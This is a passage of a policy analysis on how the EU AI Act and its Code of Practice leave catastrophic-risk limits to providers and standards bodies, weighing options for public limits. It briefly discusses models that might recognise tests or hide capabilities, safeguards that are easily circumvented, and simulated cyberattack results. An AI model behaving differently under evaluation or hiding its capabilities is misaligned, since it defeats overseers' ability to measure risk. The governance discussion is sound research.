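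These questions can test a provider's earlier judgement about the level of risk. A provider that found the risk of losing control acceptable must have had some expectation of how often its agents would misbehave. If those agents then attack another company's systems, the AI Office can compare the incident with the Model Report and ask whether the justification still holds. Accident records are used in the same way for machines, and they have the same weakness, because somebody has to suffer the incident first.

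In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three non-profit organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell objected that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The Code's drafters had raised a related concern about staffing in July 2025, when they recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit and worried that nobody there was responsible for following frontier AI developments. The AI Office has since begun to follow them. In November 2026 it presented a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's advisory forum. It also sought experts' advice on embedded evaluations of the most advanced models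 through the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories, where it can press them to make their risk tiers more comparable. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by its digital department on 28 October, interprets the Code as requiring a provider to assign four roles: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and giving assurance that the process works. The report adds a detailed checklist drawn partly from other safety-critical industries. A clear division of roles makes it harder for a dangerous decision to be made with nobody responsible for it, but all four roles are inside the provider's organisation.

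Biological risk is a good test of how much the provider still decides, because it is one of the four named risks and companies have studied it for years. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by a research organisation that specialises in AI governance, finds that providers keep considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and report this risk. Its experts in AI safety, governance and biosecurity describe three problems for the AI Office:

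- Companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so nobody can easily compare their results.
- Most evaluations concern the standard version of a model. They pay less consistent attention to settings such as trusted access programmes, which can materially change the biological risk.
- The AI Office sees little of how companies monitor new findings about biological risk, pass them up to decision-makers and respond to them.

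The first problem affects the question of acceptable risk most directly. If one company compares novices who use its model with novices who use a search engine, and another reports the model's own score on a multiple-choice test, the AI Office can't tell which model is more dangerous or show that one company has accepted ten times as much risk as the other. GovAI also recommends that providers link each capability threshold to a named response. The Code already requires a high-level description of the safeguards for each tier, so the experts evidently found such descriptions too general to show what a company would do when its model reached the threshold.

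## Whether the division holds for catastrophic risk

The gaps in Article 55 and the Code of Practice may exist only because the system is new. The European Community also had few common standards for machines in 1985, and committees worked out the details over the following decades. If the same can happen for catastrophic AI risk, legislators can keep naming the dangers and leave the methods to experts.

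### The case for the division

Legislators are well placed to decide what to prevent. They could list biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control in the preamble to the AI Act without knowing how to test a model for any of them. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, explains that the EU institutions see the whole system as based on the principle that they make the political decisions and standards bodies make "purely technical" ones. Galvagna doubts that the AI Act follows this principle. Ho-Dac (2023), a law professor who volunteers on France's AI standards committee, is more optimistic. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* argues that legislators do not abandon fundamental rights by letting standards deal with them, because harmonised standards exist to support EU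 law.

Experts know more than legislators about the methods. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that bodies such as ISO or NIST, the American standards institute, agree on a list of "precursory capabilities", abilities that a model would show before developing dangerous ones. The list would reflect a consensus among industry, academia and government, and outsiders could test for these abilities more easily than for the thresholds that companies now use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* describes how experts from these groups and from civil society began similar work on standard risk tiers.

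Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* and found that the main international standards bodies have a strong reputation, robust procedures and a record of producing effective standards. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, add that with mature standards, companies would know what the law requires and compliance costs would stay down.

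Test methods also go out of date quickly. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) rejected a hacking test that several companies had used, because models already solved about 93 per cent of it. Experts can replace such a test without a vote in Parliament. They wrote the Code of Practice in nine months, while the AI Act took more than three years. But experts are not always faster. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months, while legislators postponed the Act's deadlines in about eight months.

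Public authorities also keep the final say. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and it can question the provider of an advanced model or have the model withdrawn.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives another reason to divide the work. A regulator that limits the risk does not have to choose the safeguards. Companies then have an incentive to find cheaper and better ones, and the rule stays valid when they do. This is the most attractive feature of the New Approach, but it works only if the regulator has set a limit, and the AI Act sets none for catastrophic harm.

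### Too little experience to standardise

Under EN 45020, the state of the art rests partly on experience. There is almost no experience of AI catastrophes, so risk estimates depend on modelling and expert judgement, which Koessler and colleagues consider less reliable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says the problem is worst for loss of control because there is no relevant historical data at all.

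Roberts and Ziosi concluded that traditional standards bodies should focus on "trailing-edge" problems, which specialists already understand well, and leave "leading-edge" ones to more agile organisations. Their case study was fairness in language models, which researchers have measured for years. If standards bodies struggle to reach consensus on fairness, they will probably find it harder to agree on events that have never happened. Interviewees also said that OpenAI and several other leading AI companies were largely absent from standards work, so the committees lack some of the people with the most relevant experience.

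The pace of progress adds to the difficulty, because models can improve substantially in five months, when a committee would still be writing its first drafts of a standard. Anterola and colleagues compile results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed 11 steps on average and never finished the attack. Five months later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in six of ten attempts.

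But engineers can learn about a catastrophe before it happens. Nuclear engineers use fault trees, which trace an accident back to the failures that could cause it, and event trees, which follow a failure forward to its possible outcomes. Pumps and valves fail often enough to measure, so engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that no plant has had. The simulated network attack applies the same idea to AI. Regulators could also collect data on near misses and small-scale harm, as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

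This answer works fairly well for cyberattacks, because testers can safely rehearse the steps of an attack and real attacks are common. It is less convincing for biology. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and find that most existing tests measure the knowledge needed in the early stages. Specialists have not agreed on AI-specific tests for the stages where an attacker turns a biological agent into a weapon and delivers it, so the researchers declined to propose a numerical limit.

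The analogy with pumps fails for loss of control because a model, unlike a pump, might behave differently when it is being tested. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that evaluators check whether a model can recognise a test or hide what it can do. A standard could usefully require that check today, but evaluators would still lack the long record of failures that a nuclear engineer would use to estimate the risk.

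### How a capability threshold sets a level of risk

Developers of the most advanced models rarely state how much risk they accept. They usually define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or the company must stop. Such a threshold looks like a technical specification, so a standards committee would seem the right body to write it.

An example with invented numbers shows what else the committee would be deciding. Suppose models come in three levels of capability, and a model at each level has a known yearly chance of causing a catastrophe if it has no safeguards. The best safeguards prevent 90 per cent of these catastrophes. One committee tolerates a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and a stricter one tolerates 1 in 1,000,000.

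| Capability level | Yearly risk without safeguards | Yearly risk with safeguards | Committee tolerating 1 in 10,000 | Committee tolerating 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Permits | Permits |
| Medium | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Permits | Forbids |
| High | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Permits | Forbids |

Both committees have the same test results, safeguards and estimates. The lenient committee permits all three levels, and the strict one permits only the lowest. If each published only its capability threshold, readers would see two technical rules and could not tell that one committee had accepted a hundred times as much risk as the other.

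The example assumes that everyone knows the probabilities, that safeguards work equally well at every level, and that a risk exactly at the limit is acceptable. Changing one assumption can change the result. If safeguards prevented only half the catastrophes, the lenient committee would have to forbid the high level, and the strict committee would have to forbid everything.

The example also covers only one model. If ten companies each released a high-level model and the risks were independent, every company would meet the lenient limit, but the public would face a total risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. American space regulators faced a similar question of scope. They once limited the risk from each of three kinds of launch accident to 30 in a million, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

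Real estimates are far less certain than those in the table, even when they come from direct measurement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts, and Anterola and colleagues calculate that this result is compatible with a true success rate of about 3 to 56 per cent. Errors also multiply along a chain of events. If a disaster requires six steps and the estimate for each is off by a factor of two in the same direction, the final figure is off by a factor of 64. The true probability behind an estimate of 1 in 10,000 could then be as high as about 1 in 156 or as low as 1 in 640,000.

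Actual thresholds raise the same problem as the invented ones. In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as reaching its High threshold for cybersecurity and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the simulated attack but triggered no protocol, because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. A company can still take precautions that its policy does not require, but outsiders cannot hold it to them.

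A threshold's wording can also be stricter than the company intended. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that, if the threshold was read literally, "many models already" gave significant help to people trying to make novel biological or chemical weapons. It considered this reading too literal for the risks it had in mind and expected to revise the text. The revision may well be sensible, but it would also change how much risk the company may take before stronger safeguards apply.

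Anterola and colleagues propose one way to separate capability from risk, which is to require stronger safeguards as soon as a model can complete the whole simulated attack at all. No model had done so before 2026, so the first success is a real change and justifies closer attention without an estimate of the damage.

But deciding how strong the safeguards should be still requires deciding how much harm is tolerable. The researchers estimate that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of the level under public access. A $500 million limit would require cutting it to about 0.74 per cent. These estimates are rough because they depend on the researchers' own assumptions about access restrictions and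 leave out the help that AI gives defenders.

Koessler and colleagues have a better answer, which is to set the acceptable risk first. Experts would then model how a capability could lead to harm and work out at what point the risk would pass the limit. That would make the capability threshold a technical matter, and a standards committee could write it. But while risk estimates remain so unreliable, the researchers want the limits to inform decisions about thresholds and releases, not to determine them.

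Experience from other industries suggests that experts would not converge on a limit by themselves. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of official limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Britain considers a yearly likelihood of 1 in a million acceptable for transporting dangerous substances, while Switzerland considers 1 in a billion unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. The difference in activities may justify some of the gap.

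### When the best safeguards are inadequate

The Machinery Directive lets a manufacturer sell a saw that falls short of the safety objective if nobody can yet build a better one. The same reasoning could permit a disaster if applied to advanced AI, because a provider could install every existing safeguard, show that it had mitigated the risk as Article 55 requires, and still release a model that was far too dangerous.

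This is a realistic worry because safeguards have been weak. Raman and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that people could easily get around virtually all safeguards then in use, or remove them by further training. They recommended that some thresholds be applied without counting safeguards. In the invented example, a regulator would then judge the high-level model by its risk before safeguards, which is 1 in 1,000.

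Under the Code of Practice, a signatory that finds the remaining risk unacceptable may not proceed, however good its safeguards are. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) cites a similar rule that developers should not deploy a model if they cannot reduce its severe risks with sufficiently high confidence.

Regulators elsewhere have long combined a fixed ceiling on risk with a duty to reduce risk further where practicable. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feasibility therefore affects how far below the ceiling an operator must go, but is never grounds for accepting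 a risk above it.

A feasibility limit need not undermine the division between law and standards. But the upper limit on catastrophic AI risk exists only in a voluntary code, and each signatory sets that limit for itself.

The ceiling on risk can also rise without anyone deciding to raise it. Many companies assess marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds relative to a baseline such as an older model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk keeps growing while each step looks small. For example, if each new model is 10 per cent riskier than the last, the tenth successor is about 2.6 times as risky as the original.

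Comparing risks in this way can be reasonable. European transport regulators do it too, requiring new systems to be at least as safe as existing ones. This limits the total risk on the railway because a new train usually replaces an old one. But a new AI model is often used alongside existing models, so the comparison may not limit the total risk from AI.

### Recall after irreversible harm

Recalling a dangerous product works if the first few accidents are small and the recall prevents the rest, but not if the first accident is the catastrophe. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, for example, withdrawing the model will not stop the disease.

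Sometimes a company cannot even withdraw its model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can quickly cut off access, but if it publishes the weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can keep a copy. Raman and colleagues therefore want thresholds that prevent intolerable harm, with an extra margin of safety for models whose weights a company intends to publish.

However, some EU product rules apply before any harm occurs. Riskier medical devices need an independent assessment before sale, and signatories of the Code assess their models before release. The Commission can also restrict a model because of a near miss.

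Companies can also release a model in stages. In the cyber calculations by Anterola and colleagues, a model that is unacceptable with public access can be acceptable if only the company's own staff use it. Limited access gives the company time to discover problems while it can still withdraw the model.

These are good reasons not to dismiss the system as purely reactive, but an important gap remains because the provider of an advanced model, unlike the owner of the Kalkar reactor, needs no licence. An official who disagrees with the provider's assessment may be able to act only after the release, which is too late for a model with published weights.

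Staged release also depends on what happens at the first stage. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they make that decision. For a risk such as loss of control, internal use could already be dangerous.

Raman and colleagues want developers to prove safety in advance through safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Ziosi and colleagues are more cautious, because safety cases come from mature technologies and cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of. A well-presented case could even give false confidence. Still, an authority that reads a safety case before release can at least reject it, provided the authority has the power to stop the release and knows how much risk is too much.

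### Enforcing "assess and mitigate" without a standard

The Council wanted essential requirements to be precise enough for a certifier to apply without any standard. Some product laws meet this test easily. Galvagna mentions the law on recreational boats, which sets maximum noise levels in decibels that an inspector can check with a sound meter. Galvagna adds that, according to the EU institutions themselves, Parliament is responsible for defining the maximum exposure to a hazard.

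Article 55 falls far short of this. An inspector could fail a provider that ran no tests, or one that found a serious danger and did nothing about it. But if the two invented committees were companies, both would have assessed and mitigated the risk, and the article would give the inspector no basis for preferring one limit to the other.

Galvagna warns that imprecise requirements give political power to the standards bodies, but the bodies may not use it. In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with members of JTC 21, Gornet (2025) finds that the standards bodies avoid hard choices about values by keeping their standards general. When they do, the provider decides instead, as in the draft standard on risk management for high-risk systems.

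One possible defence of Article 55 comes from the Kalkar case, in which the judges trusted a public authority to apply an open-ended formula. The AI Office could apply Article 55 in the same way, building up a consistent practice from one model to the next. It would have some help from Article 56 of the Act, which Koessler and colleagues quote as requiring measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks.

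But proportionality requires only stronger measures for greater risks, so a lenient company and a strict one could both satisfy it. The German authority also had a clearer instruction, since the licence depended on practically ruling out the accident. Article 55 gives the AI Office no comparable instruction. The Office would have to develop one itself, and a provider could object that the legislators never imposed it.

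Another defence is that legislators could not have written a number into the law when nobody can estimate the risk reliably. This is largely right for probabilities but less persuasive for the size of the harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The European definition of systemic risk has no such figure.

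The American laws also solve only part of the problem, because they define how much harm counts as catastrophic but not how likely such harm is allowed to be. According to Anterola and colleagues, California can penalise a company for breaking its own safety framework, but not for falling below a common minimum.

The EU can write exact rules when it has the evidence. Pouget and Zuhdi describe the Commission's specifications for medical tests that detect infections such as HIV, which set out how many experiments to run, who should administer the test, what to measure and which results a test must achieve. Regulators can check a diagnostic test on many patients and count its mistakes. Until someone can measure catastrophic AI risk in a similar way, a legal limit would have to rest on judgement, and inspectors could enforce it only roughly. Even a rough limit would give inspectors something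 to enforce when no standard exists.

### Who should set the threshold

Researchers who study frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly agree that companies should not set the risk limit alone. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to set it, because it depends on value judgments about how to weigh harm against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when estimates are uncertain. Companies already make these judgments whenever they release a model, though usually without saying so. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk limits in the meantime.

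Raman and colleagues are firmer, writing that efforts to set risk tolerances "cannot be left to industry actors alone" because attitudes to risk differ between industries, institutions and countries. Infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford to repair might be a catastrophe in a poor one. They want governments to decide how much harm is tolerable and developers to prove that their models stay within the limit. Governments would need enough technical staff to check the proof.

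Aviation already works this way. Ziosi and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. For a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely, the limit is one per billion flight hours. Aircraft makers can use long experience with engines and other parts to show that they meet it. An AI regulator could set a limit with the same authority, but would find it much harder to tell whether companies had met it.

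There is less agreement about the role of standards bodies. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which experts rated possible safety measures, including a threshold for intolerable risk set by a third party, "such as a standardisation organisation or regulator". Raman and colleagues report that between 51 and 78 per cent of the experts supported this measure.

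The result shows support for taking the decision away from companies. It does not show whether participants wanted regulators in particular to make it, because the question grouped the two kinds of third party together. Only 76 of the 303 experts approached took part, and people from industry made up 8 per cent of participants, compared with 17 per cent of those approached. The organisers also told participants to assume that each measure was legally required and overseen by a competent regulator.

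Pouget and Zuhdi found that the people writing AI standards at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set acceptable levels of risk to fundamental rights, because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority. Consumer and civil rights groups agreed that such decisions belonged in the democratic process. Deciding what probability of catastrophe is acceptable is just as much a value judgement, so the same reluctance would be appropriate.

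Anterola and colleagues favour a common minimum, with companies free to be stricter. Their work illustrates a possible division of labour. They designed the tests and did the calculations, but took their main benchmark for unacceptable damage, $1 billion, from California's legislators. They had to adapt this figure from a single incident to a yearly total. They say no existing body can enforce a common minimum across companies, although the EU's Code of Practice or a later Californian law could provide a way to do so.

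For now, companies can set their risk limits without consulting anyone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one provider 0 per cent for how it set its risk tolerance. The paper found no evidence that the provider had asked the public or regulators what risk was acceptable, or compared its approach with the norms of other industries.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they intended to define thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published in September 2026, found that the thresholds developed since Seoul, including those set by companies, were still largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

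## Proposals for who should decide

Most researchers want a public authority to set the limit on catastrophic AI risk. In the EU, the obvious candidate is the Commission, which already has several related powers. Others have proposed new bodies. The consumer group ANEC has called for a permanent structure inside the Commission to assess standards, and Galvagna proposed a benchmarking institute in a 2023 paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation.

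| Option | Who decides | Legal basis | Expertise | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the acceptance criterion in a standardisation request | Commission, unless national governments vote the request down | Article 40 of the AI Act, Article 10 of the Standardisation Regulation | Officials and the groups they consult | The limit exists once the Commission issues the request, but the standard takes six years on average |
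| Common specifications | Commission, with a vote by national governments | Article 41 of the AI Act | Officials and the Act's advisory forum | Only after a request for standards has failed |
| Amend the systemic-risk thresholds | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Article 51 | AI Office | Drafting time plus three to six months for objections |
| Replace an inadequate code | Commission, with a vote by national governments | Article 56 | AI Office and a board of national officials | Perhaps a year, since the present Code took nine months |
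| Permanent assessment structure | Commission staff, checking levels that others have set | The existing duty to assess standards | Permanent technical staff | Throughout drafting, once staff are in place |
| Benchmarking institute | Depends on its mandate | Probably a new law | Specialists in measurement | Probably years |

### A limit in the standardisation request

The simplest option uses the existing procedure. When the Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard, it could specify the result the standard must achieve as well as its subject. For recruitment software, it could cap the difference between the shares of qualified men and women that a program wrongly rejects. For the most advanced models, it could cap the yearly probability of contributing to an attack that kills more than 50 people, the figure in the Californian law. The standards committee would then work out how to test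 for that result, and the Commission could check the finished standard against its request.

The draft risk management standard specifies no acceptable risk levels, so the Commission's second request for AI standards, M/613, evidently did not give the committee any. To set them, the Commission would have to write separate criteria for each type of system, and for catastrophic risk it could not yet reliably measure the probability it wants to cap.

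The EU treaties also create a legal difficulty, because they reserve the essential elements of a law to the legislators. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled a Council decision on sea border patrols because it contained political choices that belonged to Parliament and the Council acting as legislators. A provider could argue that setting the acceptable chance of mass death is the same kind of political choice, so officials cannot make it in a request to a standards body.

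For high-risk systems, the Commission could reasonably answer that a figure would only make an existing duty more precise, because Article 9 already requires somebody to judge the residual risk acceptable. That answer is weaker for Article 55, which does not mention residual risk. The same difficulty affects common specifications and any other limit that the Commission sets on its own authority.

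BEUC, the umbrella organisation of European consumer groups, wants legislators to make more of the decisions themselves. Its *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) asks them to name fields in which standards may not support EU legislation, such as the definition of ethical values or fundamental rights. It also proposes that laws under the New Legislative Framework be substantive enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, would examine each new proposal for such a law.

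That last idea is the most useful of the three, because it could catch a vague requirement before a committee starts work on it. Barring standards from whole fields is riskier. If standards could not address fundamental rights and legislators still wrote nothing more precise than "acceptable", each provider would decide alone what that meant, with even less guidance than the draft standard offers.

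The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, wants a check slightly later. Its *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* recommends assessing standardisation requests before the Commission issues them. It also says that standards must remain technical tools and not cover workers' rights or collective bargaining. An assessor could at least ask whether the request leaves a political decision to the standards committee.

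Legislators can act quickly, as they did when they postponed the AI Act's deadlines. But agreeing on a date is much easier than agreeing on how many deaths make a one-in-a-million risk unacceptable.

### Common specifications under Article 41

Common specifications are the Commission's own technical rules, and following them gives a provider the same presumption of conformity as following a cited standard. They put more pressure than standards do on providers that choose a different solution, because Article 41 of the AI Act requires those providers to justify that their solution is at least equivalent.

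The Commission's common specifications for HIV tests set the results a test must achieve, which shows that a public body can use this instrument to set a level of performance as well as a method. Adopting common specifications can be slow, however. The 2017 Regulation on medical devices set an original deadline of May 2020 for common specifications on products without a medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses, but the Commission did not adopt them until December 2022.

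The Commission cannot use Article 41 whenever it likes. It must first have requested a standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

- no standards organisation accepted the request;
- the standard missed its deadline;
- the standard does not comply with the request;
- the standard does not sufficiently address fundamental rights.

The Commission must also not have cited in the Official Journal any standard that covers the requirement, and must not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

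These conditions limit when the Commission could adopt common specifications for high-risk systems under Article 41. The risk management standard is due in March 2027, so the Commission would have trouble claiming that no standard is on the way. If it then cites the standard for the whole of Article 9, it can no longer adopt common specifications for that article. It would probably keep that option if it restricted the citation so that the standard gave no presumption of conformity for the choice of acceptable risk. The form of the citation therefore matters even if the Commission has no present plans to use Article 41.

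Article 41 also covers the duties in Article 55, but the Commission would first have to request a standard and wait for the request to fail. If it sent a request in January 2027 with a two-year deadline, and the committee missed it, the Commission could start on its own rules in 2029. It could start much sooner if the request were refused, because a standards organisation has one month to answer. Pouget and Zuhdi found experts at CEN and CENELEC reluctant to set limits where fundamental rights were concerned. If the two organisations were as reluctant to set a limit on catastrophic risk and refused the request, the decision would pass to the Commission, a public body, within weeks.

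### The 2025 omnibus and the objections to common specifications

On 21 May 2025 the Commission proposed to make common specifications available across much more of EU product law, as part of a simplification package called Omnibus IV. The accompanying staff document, European Commission (2025), lists 13 directives and seven regulations that the package would amend to digitalise paperwork and provide for common specifications. They include the laws on low-voltage equipment, simple pressure vessels, lifts and radio equipment. The AI Act is not on the list and does not need to be, because its Article 41 already provides for common specifications.

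In the radio equipment case, a power to adopt common specifications might have let the Commission replace the criteria it rejected for payment-device updates, if the conditions for adopting them were met. A single public rule would then have replaced case-by-case decisions by notified bodies.

CEN and CENELEC want common specifications to remain a last resort. They defend the present system as an independent partnership that works by consensus and brings together industry, small firms, public authorities, consumers and researchers through their national bodies, according to Zazoom Social News' *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026). If the Commission wrote many specifications of its own, companies could face two sets of technical rules, and the experts who now volunteer their time would have less reason to do so. KAN, a German body that represents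 occupational safety in standardisation, published a critical assessment of common specifications in October 2024 and a statement on the omnibus in August 2025, according to its *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*.

The argument from consensus is strong on how to build or test something, since a Commission official is unlikely to know more about welds than the people who make pressure vessels. It is weak on how much risk the public should bear, because the people who reach the consensus can't decide that for those who took no part, and a lenient limit is often the easiest one for manufacturers to agree on. Duplication is also manageable under the AI Act, because the Commission must repeal its specifications once it has cited a standard for the same requirements.

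*Common Specifications*, a policy brief by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), warns that the copyright question is unresolved and must be settled if common specifications are to be both accessible and compatible with international rules. The Commission publishes its implementing acts free of charge, so if it copied a test method from an ISO standard into one, the copyright owners would object, as ISO and IEC already have to the release of their texts. If it wrote a different method to avoid the dispute, a company exporting to Asia might have to test its product twice.

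This difficulty mostly concerns methods. The Commission could set a limit on residual risk without borrowing text from a standard, and let companies use an international test to show that they meet it. Countries have long traded with each other while accepting different levels of risk for similar activities.

The Swedish agency also objects to the timing. It fears fragmentation and uncertainty if the EU extends common specifications law by law before reforming standardisation as a whole, and wants the two closely coordinated. According to the agency, the Commission replied that the wider reform will not solve the immediate difficulties and that common specifications are needed in the meantime. The Commission has a point, since the reform proposal came more than sixteen months after the omnibus and will take longer still to adopt. But the agency's concern is also reasonable, because a company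 that has to follow one version of the fallback rules now and another in 2028 gains little from the simplification.

The omnibus reached a late stage in spring 2026. On 12 March the Council circulated a four-column table (Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026)), which negotiators use to compare the institutions' versions of a regulation with a possible compromise.

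### The Commission's powers over the most advanced models

The AI Act gives the Commission other powers that do not depend on standards. Under Article 51, it must amend the computing threshold when technical progress requires it, and can add benchmarks and indicators. It does this by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if they extend the period. This is quick for EU lawmaking, and either elected members or national governments can stop a bad decision.

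Changing the threshold, however, would not affect how much risk a provider may accept. If the Commission lowered it, more companies would have to write acceptance criteria, and if the Commission raised it, fewer would. Each of those companies would still choose its own criteria.

Article 56 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contained two powers over the Code of Practice. One let the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity in the EU. Approving the present Code this way might have extended its procedure to companies that had not signed it, though the Act does not explain exactly what general validity means. Approval would not have created a common limit, because the Code has none.

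The other power goes further, allowing the Commission to adopt common rules for carrying out the duties in Article 55 if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. This is the Commission's most direct existing way to set a public limit on catastrophic risk. It can act without waiting for a request for standards to fail, and the rules would apply to Meta, which has not signed the code, as well as to signatories. The AI Office could draw on two years of Model Reports and on the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

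The Commission would first have to reverse its finding of 1 August 2025 that the Code was adequate. The article requires regular monitoring of how well a code achieves its objectives, which suggests that the Commission could later find the Code inadequate. GovAI's conclusion that companies measure biological risk too differently to be compared would be relevant evidence. A provider might still argue that the power lapsed once an adequate code existed, or that a limit on deaths is a matter for legislators. Those arguments would probably end up in court, but at least it would be clear who had made the decision under review, and the reasons would be published.

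### New bodies for assessment and measurement

Under ANEC's proposed structure, permanent staff would check standards in place of outside consultants on contract. Over time, the staff could learn what earlier committees had accepted. If one standard allowed twice as many burns as another for a similar appliance, they could notice and ask why. They would also be public employees, so Parliament could question the commissioner about their work.

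The staff would still need to be told how much risk is acceptable. Over time they might develop their own practice, as the German nuclear authorities did under an open-ended law. That would be better than leaving the decision to each committee, but it would in effect give the decision to officials without saying so.

The benchmarking institute proposed by the Ada Lovelace Institute would address a different weakness, the lack of comparable test results. It could maintain common tests and collect the results. For the skin cancer app, it could measure the errors the app makes at each setting, but specialists in measurement are no better placed than anyone else to choose between the settings. The institute would therefore need a partner with a political mandate to make that choice.

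Some participants in the debate have gone further and discussed a European Standardisation Agency. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the digital industry, opposes the idea. Its *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025) argues that the EU should instead give more resources and authority to its existing forums, which bring together governments, standards organisations and civil society. That would be a sensible and cheaper way to coordinate, but the forums are consultative and, unlike a public agency, could not be held responsible for a limit that turned out to be too lax. Since the 2014 ruling on the EU's securities regulator, an agency could also exercise real powers, provided that legislators set detailed conditions for their use.

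### The proposal of 6 October 2026

The Commission has proposed to replace the 2012 Standardisation Regulation. The EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026) reports that Guillaume Roty, head of the Commission's standards policy unit, told a hearing in March that the revision was a core element of the Competitiveness Compass, the Commission's economic strategy. The main measures, set out in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), all concern how standards are developed and who can read them, and none settles who decides how much risk may remain.

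Several of the proposal's provisions could still indirectly affect who decides. The proposal sets clearer deadlines for standards that the Commission has requested. Under laws such as the AI Act, a missed deadline is one of the events that let the Commission write common specifications, so a firm date also determines when a public body can step in. The proposal describes common specifications as a targeted fallback, which is close to what CEN and CENELEC have asked for in principle.

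Interim deliverables would let companies use preliminary documents to support a claim of conformity while the committee finishes the full standard. For AI risk management, a provider might have been able to rely on something like the May 2026 draft ten months before the planned publication. Early use would help providers plan, but the public would be relying on a text that had passed fewer checks. If the preliminary text lets providers decide what risk is acceptable, early use only means they start doing so sooner.

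The most contested change concerns who writes the rules. The Commission wants to make more use of outside technical specifications and to let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. Nieuws.nl's *EU-normen buiten Europa* (2026), a Dutch news agency report, explains that in exceptional cases, and only with the member states' consent, this could include setting standards outside the EU in fields such as AI, cybersecurity and batteries. That possibility seems slightly at odds with the comment by Stéphane Séjourné, the commissioner responsible, that "Europe must continue to set the rules".

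The change has a good rationale for AI, and it fits Roberts and Ziosi's advice to leave frontier problems to more agile organisations. A specialist organisation could write better tests sooner, but it would be further from European voters and from the national bodies that now vote on the text. The member states' consent is a safeguard only if governments know what level of protection to insist on, so the product law needs to set that level.

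The proposal strengthens the duty of European and national standards organisations to ensure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities, and adds transparency and accountability requirements. CEN and CENELEC (2025) had agreed that more of these groups should take part, but named a lack of awareness and knowledge of the system as one of the biggest barriers. For groups that already know the system well, such as ANEC, a lack of money is probably a bigger barrier. The new transparency rules could also address some of the complaints behind the Ombudsman's inquiry if they cover the drafting stage.

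Following the recent court rulings, the EU would create free repositories where anyone could read standards developed under EU law without having to ask the Commission for them.

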